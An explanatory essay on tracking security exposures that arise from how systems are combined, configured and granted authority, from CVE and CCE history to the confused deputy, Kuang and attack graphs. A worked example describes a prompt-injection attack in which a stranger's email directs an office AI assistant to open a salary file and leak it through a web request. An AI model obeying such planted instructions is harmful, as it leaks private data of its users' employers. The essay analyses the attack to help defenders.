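# Tracking vulnerabilities that come from how systems are combined, configured and given authority

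## What a vulnerability record describes and what it leaves out

A vulnerability database is a public catalogue of security flaws in software and hardware. The best known is Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), an international list started in 1999. Each publicly disclosed flaw on the list has a short record and an identifier, so that researchers, suppliers and customers can be sure they are talking about the same flaw. The US research organisation MITRE maintains the list, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA sponsors it. Cornelißen (2026), in *100.000 CVEs*, gives one count of 97,664 records for 2026 by the morning of 14 November, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. The count by the security firm VulnCheck, which uses a slightly different method, had already passed 100,000. VulnCheck researcher Josh Bressers attributes most of the rise to people searching code with AI.

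Nearly all of this effort goes into defects, meaning faults in a product's code or design that its supplier can correct. But a system with no defective parts can still be dangerous if someone has connected the parts in an unsafe way, chosen a risky setting, or given one part more power than its job needs. An *exposure*, in this sense, is a condition that makes harm possible through composition, configuration or authority, whether or not any part is defective. (The word had a different meaning in CVE's name in 1999.) Researchers have tried to describe such conditions since the 1980s, and later to number, score and track them. Comparing them with a case that the existing system handles well shows why this is difficult.

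### One defect, from report to patch

On 26 May 2026 the maintainers of curl reserved the identifier CVE-2026-9545 for a flaw that Eunsoo Kim, of a Microsoft code security team, had found. Curl is a free program for transferring data over networks, and many other programs include its library, libcurl. The full record is in GCVE (2026), a public database that republishes CVE records alongside data from other catalogues.

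A program that connects to a secure website should check the site's certificate, its cryptographic proof of identity, before sending anything private. HTTP/3, a recent version of the web's transfer protocol, lets a returning visitor save time by sending some data early. Affected versions of libcurl could send this early data before enforcing a failed certificate check. If an attacker replaced the real server with an impostor between two visits, the attacker could receive the second request, including any sensitive data in it.

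Curl's maintainers could reserve the identifier themselves because the project is a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA), an organisation allowed to assign CVE identifiers within an agreed scope. Many CNAs are suppliers, and the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) give the first opportunity to the CNA with the most appropriate scope, which is often the product's supplier. If the supplier is not a CNA, MITRE acts as a last resort, and it accepts requests directly from the discoverer when the supplier cannot be reached or refuses to ask. Even with these fallbacks, the process presupposes a named product and, normally, somebody answerable for it.

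A vulnerability record also presupposes a fault that other people can confirm. Another curl flaw from the same batch of advisories, described in OSV's *CURL-CVE-2026-8926* (2026), is simple to confirm. It arises when a user keeps passwords in a file and asks curl to log in under a name that the file does not contain. Curl could then pick up a different user's password for the same site. Anyone can create such a file, run an old version and watch the wrong password go out, then run a fixed version and see that it no longer does. OSV, a database for open-source software, also stores digital fingerprints of the affected functions and lines, which scanners can use to locate the defect in source code.

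The record also gives a weakness type from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), which catalogues the kinds of mistake behind the individual vulnerabilities listed in CVE. Curl's maintainers filed the early-data flaw under CWE-200, the disclosure of sensitive information to someone not entitled to it. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) instead entered a code meaning that there was too little information to choose a type. Classification assumes that a fault resembles known faults, and even a well-documented one may match its type only loosely.

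The record also includes a severity score from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates vulnerabilities from 0 to 10. CISA gave the early-data flaw 7.5, which counts as High and is made up of 3.9 for ease of exploitation and 3.6 for impact. An attacker can exploit the flaw over the network, without an account or any action from the user, and may seriously damage confidentiality. Curl's own maintainers rated the same flaw Low, and the software company Red Hat rated it Moderate. CISA rated the attack as low in complexity, but according to curl's description, it requires a cached session, an option enabled by the calling program, and an impostor server. Those preconditions probably explain much of the gap between the ratings, though the record gives no reasons. All three ratings describe the flaw in general and don't reflect what a given company sends through libcurl, whether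 medical records or weather reports.

The standards body NIST runs the NVD, which takes in CVE records. New records typically appear there within an hour, according to the NVD, and this one took just under an hour. Staff can then add a weakness type, a CVSS score and a machine-readable statement of the affected products, but they no longer do so for every record. In April 2026, NIST (2026) announced that submissions had risen 263% between 2020 and 2025, and that it would concentrate on flaws known to be under attack and flaws in critical software or software that the federal government uses. It also stopped routinely adding its own score where a CNA had supplied one.

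A company uses the product statement to find out whether a flaw affects it. The statement names products using a standard scheme, Common Platform Enumeration, and a scanner compares those names and version numbers with the software on the company's machines. The NVD notes that this works as long as the company knows the right product identifier. The comparison can also go wrong when sources list different affected versions. Curl's record gives three ranges of affected versions, ending in fixes at 8.14.2, 8.16.1 and 8.20.1, while the NVD's statement has a single range from 8.11.0 up to, but not including, 8.21.0. A scanner that relied on the NVD would therefore flag version 8.14.2, which curl's maintainers consider fixed. Somebody could settle that disagreement by looking at the code. In September 2026, CISA proposed a framework for better records, according to Mascellino (2026) in *CISA Charts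 New "Quality Era" for Global CVE Program*. One possible measure is how often records need correcting after publication, but CISA set no targets.

Stefan Eissing wrote the repair for the early-data flaw. A company that uses curl installs a fixed version, scans again and closes its ticket. Each place that runs the software has to install the fix separately, and this sometimes happens slowly. For another curl flaw, Debian's *CVE-2026-18924* page lists two older releases of the operating system as still vulnerable, with notes calling the issue minor, and two newer releases as fixed. A CNA can assign an identifier before a fix exists, but the routine is largely organized around having one, since the record has a place for the fixed version and the customer's job is to install it.

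### Danger without a defect

Salomon, Shaked and Noga (2026) observe in *The Vulnerability With No CVE*, a position paper from the company Bluebear Security, that this routine works best when "a weakness can be named, located, and remediated". They also list conditions that create danger even though no software function is broken, including excessive privilege, unsafe defaults and gaps in architecture. It helps to sort these conditions by the source of the danger.

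Composition is how separate components are connected so that the output or power of one reaches another. Suppose an online shop prints the last four digits of a customer's card on its receipts to show which card paid, and a phone company uses the same four digits to verify callers' identity. Each practice might pass a review on its own, but together they let anyone who finds a discarded receipt take over the customer's phone account, and each company can fairly say that the problem lies with the other.

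Configuration can create a vulnerability even when only one product is involved. For example, an accountant who cannot give a colleague access to the payroll folder might lose patience and make the folder public. The setting is explained and the storage service applies it correctly, so the exposure does not come from a flaw in the service.

Authority is what someone or something has permission to do. Suppose a building manager gives the night cleaner a master key because cutting a separate key for each floor would be a nuisance. The locks work and the cleaner is honest, but anyone who tricks the cleaner or steals the key can get into the records room, which the cleaner never needed to enter.

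These sources of danger can occur together, and the line between them and defects is blurred. Under the CVE Program's rules, a CNA should usually treat an insecure *default* setting as a vulnerability, but not a well-documented change that an authorised user made. If the payroll folder had been public by default when the accountant created it, with no warning, the storage supplier's product might well have been assigned a CVE.

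### The office assistant

AI systems that can act bring all of this together. A language model on its own only produces text. Surrounding software can give it *tools*, which are functions the software runs when the model requests them, such as opening a file or fetching a web page. An *agent* is an AI system that chooses and carries out actions through tools to complete a task. The Model Context Protocol, or MCP, is a common way to connect AI systems to outside tools and data. In *prompt injection*, an attacker places text in material an AI system reads, and that text makes the system follow the attacker's instructions. This works because the user's request and the material reach the model as one body of text, and the model cannot reliably tell which parts to obey.

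Salomon and colleagues use the term *effective authority* for everything an agent can cause, given its combined tools, credentials, network reach and enforced controls. It covers more than any single entry in a permissions table, but less than the tools' full list of advertised operations, because it excludes actions that a control reliably blocks.

A firm might set up an office assistant that can read an employee's incoming mail, open their private files and send web requests. The employee asks for a summary of new messages, which include an email from a stranger. Below an ordinary enquiry, the email contains instructions to find the file of salary figures and request a web page whose address contains those figures. If the model complies, the file tool opens the file and the web tool sends the request. The attacker owns the server at that address and reads the salaries in its log, while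 the employee may see only the summary.

Every component behaved as documented. The mail tool delivered a message addressed to the employee. The file tool confirmed that the employee was entitled to open the file. The web tool fetched the address it received. The model's supplier had warned customers that the model might follow instructions in material it reads.

Suppliers can make the leak less likely by training models to resist such instructions, so there is some merit in the view that the model is defective, regardless of any warning, and that its supplier should fix it. But resistance comes in degrees, and the same email may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, so no version number cleanly separates vulnerable models from fixed ones. The harm also depends on things outside the model. If the assistant's tools had no way to send data out, the same model might follow the instructions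 in the stranger's email just as readily, but the salaries would stay inside the firm.

The firm can remedy this itself, without a new version of any software. It could limit web requests to a short list of trusted addresses. It could also require the employee to approve each request, although Salomon and colleagues warn that badly placed approvals tire people until they click through them. Removing one of the assistant's other abilities would help less, because without file access it could still leak the mail, and without mail access it could still encounter hostile text on a web page.

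Agents have ordinary defects too. Salomon and colleagues mention CVE-2025-55284, in the confirmation step of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, and CVE-2025-55012, in the permission checks of the agent panel in the code editor Zed. Both had affected versions and patches. If the office assistant's file tool ignored permissions and opened the director's files for a junior employee, that would also be an ordinary defect, and a CVE record would suit it well.

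### Filling in the record

Suppose someone at the firm notices the danger before an attacker does and tries to report it. MITRE's request form has fields for the problem type, the vendor or project, the product, the version, a description and a reference. The CVE Program's record format requires much the same information and adds optional fields, including one for the configurations needed to exploit the vulnerability. The table compares the early-data flaw in curl with the office assistant.

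| Field | Curl flaw | Office assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor and product | The curl project; curl | No faulty product to name; the finished assistant exists only inside the firm |
| Affected versions | Three ranges between 8.11.0 and 8.20.0 | None; the condition began when the firm joined the three abilities |
| Fixed versions (optional) | 8.14.2, 8.16.1, 8.20.1 | None; the remedy is a change of permissions or connections |
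| Problem type | CWE-200 | Possible, at least in free text |
| Description | A paragraph on early data | Possible |
| Public reference | Curl's advisory and the original bug report | Only if the firm publishes details of its own set-up |
| Configurations needed (optional) | Left empty; the description gives the conditions | Possible as text, but the field is for conditions of exploiting a vulnerability that the record has already tied to a product |

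A reporter could still produce a valid record, because the format accepts "N/A" as a vendor and "unknown" as the status of a product's versions. But the record would be of little use, since no scanner could match it to anything. Naming the parts would be worse, because if the record listed the mail tool as affected, every customer of that tool would receive an alarm, including those who had never connected it to private files or the open web. The CVE Program's rules also advise against assigning identifiers for products that were never publicly available, such as the assistant the firm assembled.

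The NVD's product statements can already express that an application is vulnerable only when it runs on a particular operating system. But those statements combine only the names and versions of products. They have no place to record that the assistant opens files with the employee's own access rights, that it can send web requests to any address, or that nobody approves those requests first. These facts determine whether the salaries can be sent outside the firm. If an administrator switched on web requests on Monday and switched them off again on Friday, the danger would appear and disappear within the week, but an inventory of the firm's software would not change.

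## 1988 to 2005: research shows that safe parts can form an unsafe system

In about 1977 Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, lost its billing records because of a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a machine can run. Norm Hardy describes the incident in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), and calls his account "nearly true" because he changed some inessential details. Anyone could run the compiler and name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics about how people used the programming language and stored them in a system directory called SYSX, so staff gave it permission to write files there. The same directory held the billing records.

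A user learned the name of the billing file and gave it as the destination for the debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which confirmed that the compiler had permission to write in SYSX. The debugging output then overwrote the billing file. Hardy called the compiler a *confused deputy*, a term that now covers any program that someone can trick into misusing its legitimate authority.

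Hardy looked for faulty code and could not find any. Programmers could not reasonably have made the compiler block writes to SYSX, because the directory did not exist when they wrote that part of the compiler, and some users might have good reason to send output there. A list of forbidden files would need updating whenever someone added a sensitive file. In Hardy's view, the code was correct when written and became wrong when staff granted the extra permission, which makes this an early and clear case of an exposure without a defect.

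Tymshare first let the compiler state whether it was using its own authority or the user's. But some programs soon needed more than two kinds of authority, and the rules for opening a file had already grown to include fourteen "ands" and "ors". Hardy preferred *capabilities*, tokens that both identify a file and grant permission to use it. A user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user with no right to change the billing records would have no capability for them to give. However, capabilities work best as the foundation of an operating system, and Hardy warned that adding them to an existing design could combine the disadvantages of both. Rajani, Garg and Rezk later proved in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* that access control and capabilities are fundamentally different, and formally defined what it means for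 a program to be free of confused deputy attacks.

### Two secure programs that leak when joined

*Noninterference and the composability of security properties* (McCullough, 1988) showed that a system can be insecure even when each of its components has been correctly proven secure on its own.

A system that handles both secret and public information has *noninterference* if its public outputs would be the same whatever its secret users did. Systems that behave partly at random need a looser version, under which any public output must be compatible with any secret input. Someone who sees only the public side then learns nothing about the secret inputs.

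*Lecture 12, April 24* (2026), from a UC Davis course on information security, gives an example with two programs called cat and dog. In a slightly simplified version, each program receives secret messages, sends others at unpredictable times, and counts both. After a while, it stops counting and publicly outputs 0 if the total is even or 1 if it is odd.

Neither program leaks anything on its own. If cat outputs 1, it may have received one message and sent none, or received none and sent one. An observer who doesn't know how many messages cat sent cannot work out anything about how many it received.

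Suppose an engineer connects the programs so that each sends its secret messages to the other, while cat can still receive secret messages from outside. Cat sends three messages to dog, and dog sends two back. If nothing arrives from outside, both programs count the same five messages and output 1. If one message arrives from outside, cat counts six and outputs 0, while dog still counts five and outputs 1. Different outputs therefore reveal that a secret message came in from outside, provided that no message was still in transit when the counting stopped. In each program alone, the unpredictable messages hid whether a secret message had arrived. Once the programs are connected, both count those unpredictable messages, so comparing the outputs cancels their effect.

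McCullough proposed a stricter property called restrictiveness. *A hookup theorem for multilevel security* (McCullough, 1990) explains that systems with this property keep it when connected. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved another of his ideas, that ordinary noninterference is also preserved when systems are connected without feedback, meaning that nothing a component sends out can affect what it later receives. Cat and dog send each other messages, so this guarantee does not cover them. Stricter properties can also rule out safe systems. Strong noninterference, described in the UC Davis lecture, is preserved when systems are connected, but it rules out a system that only copies public information to secret users, even though such a system cannot leak a secret.

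### Kuang and the search for chains of permissions

Most organisations had no proofs about their computers. Their users kept changing the permissions, and they needed a way to find dangerous combinations of permissions. *Rule Based Analysis of Computer Security* (Baldwin, 1987), a doctoral thesis at MIT, describes a program called Kuang that did this for the operating system Unix. Baldwin's starting point was that even an operating system certified to work as specified could be insecure if people set it up badly, so he was not looking for software bugs.

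When a Unix user logs in, for instance, the system runs the commands in a start-up file in the user's home directory. Anyone who can edit that file can add commands that will run with the user's privileges at the next login. Baldwin's *Kuang*, which describes a simpler version of the program, expresses such tricks as rules with a goal, a condition and a subgoal. Here the goal is to act as the user, the condition is that the start-up file exists, and the subgoal is to be able to replace it.

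Kuang searched backward from the attacker's final goal, usually to become the *super-user*, the account with complete control of the machine. One way to do that is to replace the password file. Anyone who can write in the directory that contains the file can replace it, so the program would next look for ways to gain write access to that directory. It continued until it reached something the attacker could already do or ran out of new subgoals.

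On one MIT machine, the search produced this chain:

1. Every user belonged to a group called MIT, whose members could edit the start-up file of a user whom Baldwin calls Tom.
2. Tom belonged to a group whose members could edit the start-up file of another user, Dick.
3. Dick belonged to the staff group, whose members could replace the password file and so become super-user.

Any user could therefore take over the machine through Tom and Dick. Baldwin traced the problem to two wrong decisions about who could edit start-up files. Neither Tom nor Dick could easily have noticed the problem, because Tom's file looked harmless to anyone who did not also know about Dick's.

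Baldwin ran an early version of Kuang on about 30 computers at MIT. The first run almost always found a way for every user to become super-user. On three machines whose staff were trying to keep them secure, regular runs found about two new problems a month. Some of these came from administrators' sensible habit of renaming an important system file to preserve its date and then editing a copy. The copy received default permissions instead of the original ones.

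The search took about 15 seconds on a system with 100 users and 10 groups, and about 40 seconds with 1,100 users and 30 groups. The time depended mainly on the number of groups, because there were many more ways to get from one group to another than from a user to a group.

These results are good evidence that dangerous combinations of permissions were common at MIT and kept returning after people fixed them. They are weaker evidence of how many problems Kuang missed. Baldwin reports that Kuang detected every problem of this kind in the published literature, but he had used that literature to write its rules.

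Ramakrishnan and Sekar (2002), in *Model-Based Analysis of Configuration Vulnerabilities*, tried to reduce this dependence on known tricks. They first wrote down something that should never happen, such as an ordinary user overwriting the system's log files. They then combined descriptions of how the file system, the privileged programs and other components behave into a model of the whole computer. Finally, they used *model checking*, an automated search through the states a model can reach, to look for any sequence of events that broke the rule, without needing to know the sequence in advance.

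The descriptions take more work to write than a list of tricks. The model also had infinitely many possible states, so the researchers had to group states together to make the search possible. They demonstrated the method only on a simplified version of Unix but expected it to become feasible for realistic systems soon.

### Attack graphs

Networks have the same problem on a larger scale. Companies traditionally tested theirs by hiring *red teams*, people who attack a system with its owner's permission. A red team can show that an attack path exists, but it cannot guarantee that it has explored every path, as Jha notes in *Model Checking and Security* (2008). Jha, Oleg Sheyner and Jeannette Wing worked on an automated alternative, part of which they described in *Minimization and Reliability Analyses of Attack Graphs* (2002). Some of the same material appeared in a better-known paper by Sheyner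 and colleagues later that year.

Suppose a company has a public web server and an internal database. A firewall lets outsiders reach only the web server, which can itself reach the database. The web server has a flaw that lets outsiders run commands on it, and one of its files contains the database password. The analysis goes as follows:

1. An analyst describes the starting state, including the machines, the permitted connections, the flaw and the location of the password.
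2. The analyst lists the attacker's possible actions. Each action has conditions that must hold beforehand and effects that hold afterward. Reading the password, for example, requires control of the web server.
3. The analyst states the opposite of the attacker's goal as a claim to test: "No outsider ever gains access to the database."
4. A model checker looks for a sequence of actions that breaks the claim. Here the attacker exploits the flaw, reads the password and logs in to the database. This is an *attack path*, a sequence of individually possible steps that leads from an attacker's starting point to harm.
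5. The program collects every such sequence and merges the parts they share. The result is an *attack graph*, whose points are states of the network and whose arrows are the attacker's actions.

Ordinary model checkers could already find one counterexample to a claim. According to Jha, the innovation was to output all of them in a compact form. A company that sees only one attack path may close it and leave another open.

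A vulnerability database might have a record for the flaw in the web server, but not for the stored password or the connection to the database. The company could protect the database by patching the flaw, which requires a fix from a supplier. It could also protect it without a supplier's help, by removing the password from the web server or blocking the connection.

The number of states grows very quickly. If 30 things about a network can each be true or false, there are over a billion combinations. A model checker also treats each order of the attacker's actions as a separate case, and ten independent actions can happen in more than 3.6 million orders. Much of the work of checking these orders is wasted, since an attacker who takes over two machines usually ends up in the same position whichever comes first.

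*Scalable, Graph-Based Network Vulnerability Analysis* (Ammann and colleagues, 2002) dealt with this by assuming that the attack is *monotonic*, meaning that an attacker never has to give up one advantage to gain another. The analysis then needs to include each advantage only once. The assumption is not always true, because an exploit might crash a program that a later step needs, but it errs on the side of caution by treating that step as still possible.

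MulVAL, a network analyser that Xinming Ou, Sudhakar Govindavajhala and Andrew Appel presented in 2005, works similarly but uses logical deduction instead of searching through states. *Facts* describe the network, such as which programs run on which machines, which programs have known flaws and which connections the firewall permits. *Rules* describe what attackers can do given these facts. One rule is that if an attacker can reach a program over the network, and the program has a flaw that lets outsiders run commands, the attacker can run commands with that program's privileges.

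The software applies the rules to the facts, adds any conclusions to the facts and repeats this until no new facts appear. If "the attacker can read the database" is among the conclusions, the facts and rules that produced it form an attack path.

This method scales much better than a search through every state. If each conclusion concerns at most two machines, such as "an attacker on this machine can reach that one", a network of 1,000 machines has at most a million conclusions of each type. Even if each machine had only two states, safe or compromised, a search through every state might have to check 2 to the power of 1,000 combinations, a number with more than 300 digits.

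### The office assistant as facts and rules

The office assistant that leaks salaries makes a small enough case to work through by hand. Five facts describe it:

1. Strangers can put text in the mail that the assistant reads.
2. The model may follow instructions in material it reads.
3. The assistant can open the salary file.
4. The assistant can send web requests to any address.
5. Nobody has to approve those requests.

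Two rules describe how the facts combine:

- **Rule A:** If strangers can put text in material that the assistant reads, and the model may follow instructions in that material, then strangers can direct the assistant.
- **Rule B:** If strangers can direct the assistant, the assistant can open a file, and it can send web requests to any address without approval, then strangers can obtain the contents of that file.

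At first, only Rule A applies. From facts 1 and 2, it gives a sixth fact, that strangers can direct the assistant. Rule B now applies to facts 3 to 6 and gives a seventh, that strangers can obtain the salaries. Another pass through the rules adds no new facts, so the search ends.

If the firm limits web requests to a short list of trusted addresses that no stranger can read from, Fact 4 is no longer true. Rule A still applies, so a stranger's email can still direct the assistant. But Rule B no longer applies, and no other rule provides a path to the salaries.

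Removing any one of the five facts would break this path. The firm can change facts 3, 4 and 5 in its own settings. Removing fact 1 would require keeping strangers' mail away from the assistant, which would defeat much of the purpose of having it summarise mail. Fact 2 is a property of the model, so the firm cannot simply switch it off.

The choice is harder when there are several paths. If strangers' text can also reach the assistant through shared documents, and the assistant can also send mail to outsiders without approval, there are two ways in and two ways out, which make four paths through which the salaries could leak. Restricting web requests cuts only two. The firm could cut all four by closing both ways out or by removing the assistant's access to the salary file. Removing access is the smallest solution because it takes only one change, but it might not be the best if the assistant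 is supposed to help with payroll.

Jha and colleagues call this kind of problem minimization. Each path is a set of facts, and the task is to find the smallest set of changes that removes at least one fact from every path. This is the hitting set problem, and finding the exact answer can take an impractical amount of time in large cases. A common shortcut is to repeatedly make the change that cuts the most remaining paths. The resulting set of changes is often small, though not always the smallest possible.

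### What the search can miss

An attack graph can be wrong if the facts and rules behind it are wrong or incomplete. If the firm had forgotten to record that the assistant could send mail, the search would have shown no path after the change to web requests, even though the salaries could still have left by mail. The simpler version of Kuang had similar gaps. It did not account for the way Unix looks for programs in a series of directories, so it missed the possibility that an attacker might plant a false program in one of them. It also left out password guessing. Baldwin listed these omissions and thought most would be easy to correct, but a user who saw a clean result would have had no reason to suspect them.

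Some facts can be collected automatically. InformIT's description of a later attack-graph tool lists vulnerability scans, machine inventories and firewall rules as possible sources. These sources cover software and connections fairly well, but they would not show which employee's files an assistant can open or whether anyone approves its requests. The facts also go out of date. A clean result could not be trusted for long on the MIT machines that produced two new problems a month.

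Even with complete facts, the number of paths can become unmanageable. A network with five layers of ten machines, in which each machine can reach every machine in the next layer, has only 50 machines and 400 connections, but 100,000 paths from the first layer to the last. A program can easily store the connections and find out whether any path exists without listing them all. A person who wants to read the paths one by one, or a program that needs the full list to choose the best changes, has a much harder task.

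AI agents are harder to describe with rules than the Unix systems Kuang analysed. When a Unix user logs in, the system runs the start-up file every time, so a rule can describe exactly what will happen. Nobody can specify an agent's next step in advance. It may or may not obey a hostile email, and Salomon and colleagues point out that a coding agent also changes course in response to failures, so the same permissions could lead to an altered database in one session and a transfer of login details in another.

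One response is to assume the worst. The tool that InformIT describes treats a vulnerability as exploitable if it potentially could be, and Rule A similarly requires only that the model *may* follow a stranger's instructions. This assumption is more realistic when an attacker can keep trying. If a model obeyed a hostile email only once in 100 independent attempts, an attacker who sent 200 emails would have about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once.

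But the assumption also makes the search less selective. Rule A applies to almost any agent that reads outside material, including many that companies have good reasons to use. The search can show that harm is possible, but it cannot show which of these agents needs attention first without an estimate of how likely each step is.

Rule B has a different weakness. It covers only one way of getting data out, and an agent that can write and run its own programs might find another that nobody thought to include. It is therefore safer to write rules about what the surrounding controls allow than about what the agent is likely to do. If a firewall outside the agent's control blocks every connection except those to a few trusted addresses, even an unexpected plan to send the salaries over the network has to use one of those addresses. The firm then has to make sure that none of them would pass the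 data on, which is a much smaller task than predicting everything the agent might try.

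## 1999 to 2012: configuration issues leave the CVE list and get their own identifiers and scores

A program like Kuang could find a dangerous setting on one machine, but organisations had no shared name for what it found. In the late 1990s even ordinary software flaws had no common names. David Mann and Steven Christey worked at MITRE, which checked its own computers with security products from several companies. Their paper *Towards a Common Enumeration of Vulnerabilities* (1999) described a flaw in NFS, a system for sharing files over a network. Two products used different names for the flaw, and a public advisory covered it only together with other problems. When Mann and Christey looked for NFS problems in general, they found 20 entries in one database and 4 in another.

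Staff could match the entries by hand, but every pair of databases needed its own set of matches, so ten databases needed 45 sets. Matching each database to one shared list would take only ten. Mann and Christey called this list a Common Vulnerability Enumeration. Each entry would have only a unique name and a description, because people who disagreed about how to classify vulnerabilities might still agree on a plain list of them. Mann and Christey pointed out that chemists had a list of 33 elements more than 80 years before Mendeleev created his periodic table.

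The two researchers wanted the list to cover more than faulty code. They warned that misconfigurations would be hard to fit into a database organised around software faults. One of the four sample entries in their paper was "NFS world export", which means sharing files with any computer that requests them. It was the only one of the four without a matching advisory from CERT, a centre that warned the public about security problems.

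### The argument over "vulnerability"

MITRE had a draft list of 663 entries by 28 April 1999, according to *The Development of a Common Enumeration of Vulnerabilities and Exposures* (Baker, Christey and colleagues, 1999). The list let MITRE compare security products directly, and it found that one covered 30% of the entries and another 41%. An Editorial Board of toolmakers, academics and other security specialists began voting on the entries. Members could not agree on whether some of them were vulnerabilities at all.

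One of these problems was *finger*, a service that gives out information about a computer's users. It worked as its designers intended, and many organisations ran it without concern. Others banned it because an attacker could use the information to plan a break-in.

Most messages on the CVE Editorial Board's mailing list favoured a narrow definition, limited to problems that anyone would call a vulnerability. But in the Board's *CD PROPOSAL* (1999), Christey reported that a number of members wanted a broader one. He had learned this from a review meeting and from the votes of people who rarely wrote to the list, and he called it one of the strongest arguments against treating silence as agreement.

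A later message, the CVE Editorial Board's *IMPORTANT* (1999), proposed a compromise that would add a second term, "exposure", and rename the list Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures. Stephen Northcutt, a Board member at the US Defense Department, liked the idea. But in the CVE Editorial Board's *CD MODIFICATION* (1999), he asked whether the Board had just created "a back door way to call finger a vulnerability" if running finger counted as an exposure.

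The Board accepted the new terms that August. CVE's *Definition* describes a *universal vulnerability* as a problem under any common security policy that does something to limit the threat from attackers. Such a vulnerability lets an attacker run commands as another user, access restricted data, pose as someone else, or disable a service.

An *exposure* was a state that did not meet this test but was still a problem under some reasonable policy. It might help an attacker gather information or hide, for example, or give the attacker a likely way in. The definition also covered any "capability that behaves as expected, but can be easily compromised". The Board's examples included:

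| Universal vulnerabilities | Exposures |
|---|---|
| The web program phf, which let outsiders run commands | Running finger |
| A password file that any user could change | Audit settings in Windows NT that did not suit the organisation |
| A default password | Running a service that attackers often target, such as a web or mail server |
| Smurf, an attack that floods a network | Using encryption that is trivial to break |

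The Board separated vulnerabilities from exposures by how widely people would agree that something was a problem, not by whether a product was defective. It classed default passwords and open password files as universal vulnerabilities, though both are matters of configuration, and the use of trivial encryption as an exposure, though that could result from bad design. The 1999 meaning of "exposure" therefore overlaps only partly with the modern one, which is danger that arises from how systems are combined, configured or given authority.

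The old definition covered states in a "set of systems" as well as in a single system, and it included capabilities that worked as expected, so the office assistant that leaks salaries would arguably have qualified.

### Too many settings for one list

The agreement that configuration problems belonged on the list left open how to count them. The July 1999 rules in the CVE Editorial Board's *CONTENT DECISION* (1999) merged similar problems to keep the number down. A missing password on the all-powerful root account counted as the same problem as a missing password on a guest account, and options that shared a checkbox also counted as one. But the rules separated settings that let someone gain extra access, such as sharing an entire disk, from settings that gave only the access specified, such as sharing a CD drive.

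Broad entries like these were of limited help to administrators, who, as Baker and colleagues noted, need to know exactly which account has the default password. But there were dozens if not hundreds of well-known accounts without passwords, and thousands of registered port numbers, each of which could indicate a network service that an organisation might want to forbid. The researchers concluded that listing each of these problems in CVE would be impractical or impossible. It would make the list harder to maintain and search, and less useful for comparing databases.

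The market also influenced the move to list configuration issues separately. According to Mann's slides, *CVE & CCE Overview* (2006), vulnerability scanners dominated from 2000 to 2003, when CVE concentrated on software flaws. Products that audit configurations became more popular in 2004, and MITRE began to study whether it could give configuration issues their own list. It drafted lists for Windows and Sun's Solaris operating system in 2005. By 2006 the Windows draft had over 500 issues, and a working group that included Microsoft, Sun, Symantec and NIST was reviewing the new scheme, the Common Configuration Enumeration (CCE).

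The documented reason for keeping many settings out of CVE is that there are so many of them, and the growth of auditing probably explains why MITRE began the second list when it did. Mann's timeline lists no vote to remove configuration issues, so the separation may have been gradual. In his slides, Mann roughly equates vulnerabilities with software flaws and exposures with configuration issues. The division the Board adopted in 1999 was less tidy, because it counted a default password, which is a configuration issue, as a universal vulnerability.

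### An entry that does not give the right answer

MITRE's *About CCE Entries* includes a sample entry for an option in the Windows firewall, which can keep a log of the network traffic it blocks:

| Part of the entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Identifier | CCE-3280-5 |
| Description | The "Log Dropped Packets" option should be configured correctly for the firewall's standard profile |
| Parameter | Enabled or disabled |
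| Technical mechanisms | A key in the Windows registry, a group policy template, or the firewall's own settings window |

Entries also list the guides or tools that discuss the setting. The final 5 in the identifier is a check digit, which helps catch copying errors.

The description calls for the *correct* setting, which MITRE deliberately left unspecified because experts disagreed. Windows can lock an account after a certain number of failed logins. A tool from the US Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) set the number at 3, while the Center for Internet Security (CIS), a non-profit organisation, set it at 50. A low number makes passwords harder to guess but locks out more people who have forgotten theirs. Both recommendations concern the same setting, so CCE treats the number as a parameter of one entry.

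This solved part of the counting problem. If each possible value had its own entry, the lockout setting alone would need dozens. MITRE's draft *CCE List Editorial Policies* (2006) required only one entry even for a folder with a practically endless number of possible permissions. MITRE still gave each network service its own entry for how it starts. The later guidance also gave separate identifiers to similar settings on different systems, such as Windows 2000 and Windows XP, although the 2006 draft would have combined those settings.

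A setting qualified for an identifier only if software could check it. "Use strong passwords" did not qualify because analysts would interpret it differently. For Windows XP, MITRE replaced it with five settings, including the minimum password length and the number of old passwords the system remembers. The rule that a computer should be in a locked room did not qualify either, because a program on the computer cannot check whether the room is locked.

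### From checklist to automated check

The US government keeps a public collection of security checklists for operating systems and applications. According to NIST's *National Checklist Program Repository*, security products can run some of the checks automatically if the checklists follow the Security Content Automation Protocol (SCAP), a set of standards for exchanging security information. Common Configuration Enumeration (CCE) was one of the six original SCAP standards.

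For the lockout setting, an automated check works roughly as follows:

1. The author of a checklist chooses a value, such as 3, and labels the requirement with the CCE identifier.
2. The checklist refers to a machine-readable test that finds the setting on a computer.
3. A scanner runs the test and compares the result with the chosen value.
4. The scanner reports whether the computer passed, alongside the identifier.

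A computer that allows ten attempts would fail a checklist based on DISA's value and pass one based on CIS's maximum of 50. The shared identifier shows that both results concern the same setting, so an auditor can tell that the difference comes from the checklists rather than the scanners. The *Statement of CCE Implementation* from Qualys, a security company, describes how users of its scanner can click an identifier to see the related requirements in NIST's catalogue of security controls. The scanner shows the identifiers only if the checklist includes them.

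CCE gave identifiers to conditions that CVE could not list efficiently, and left the decision about what was safe to whoever wrote the checklist. It handled combinations less well. Under the 2006 rules, a statement that combined several settings had to be split, and only the parts received identifiers. Settings that affected each other also had separate entries. For example, when Windows shares a folder over a network, a remote user's access depends on both the permissions of the share and the permissions of the underlying files. CCE had an entry for each, but an administrator could not tell from either one whether the user could open a file.

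The same problem would arise with the office assistant. If its access to mail, access to files and permission to send web requests were settings that software could check, each could have a CCE identifier. But the combination that makes the leak possible would not have one, so two firms that discovered it would have no common name for it.

### How NIST scored a setting

An organisation with hundreds of failed checks has to decide which to fix first. Scarfone and Mell (2010) proposed rating configuration issues from 0 to 10 in NIST's *The Common Configuration Scoring System (CCSS)*. CCSS adapted CVSS, the system for scoring software flaws, much as AIVSS later did for AI agents.

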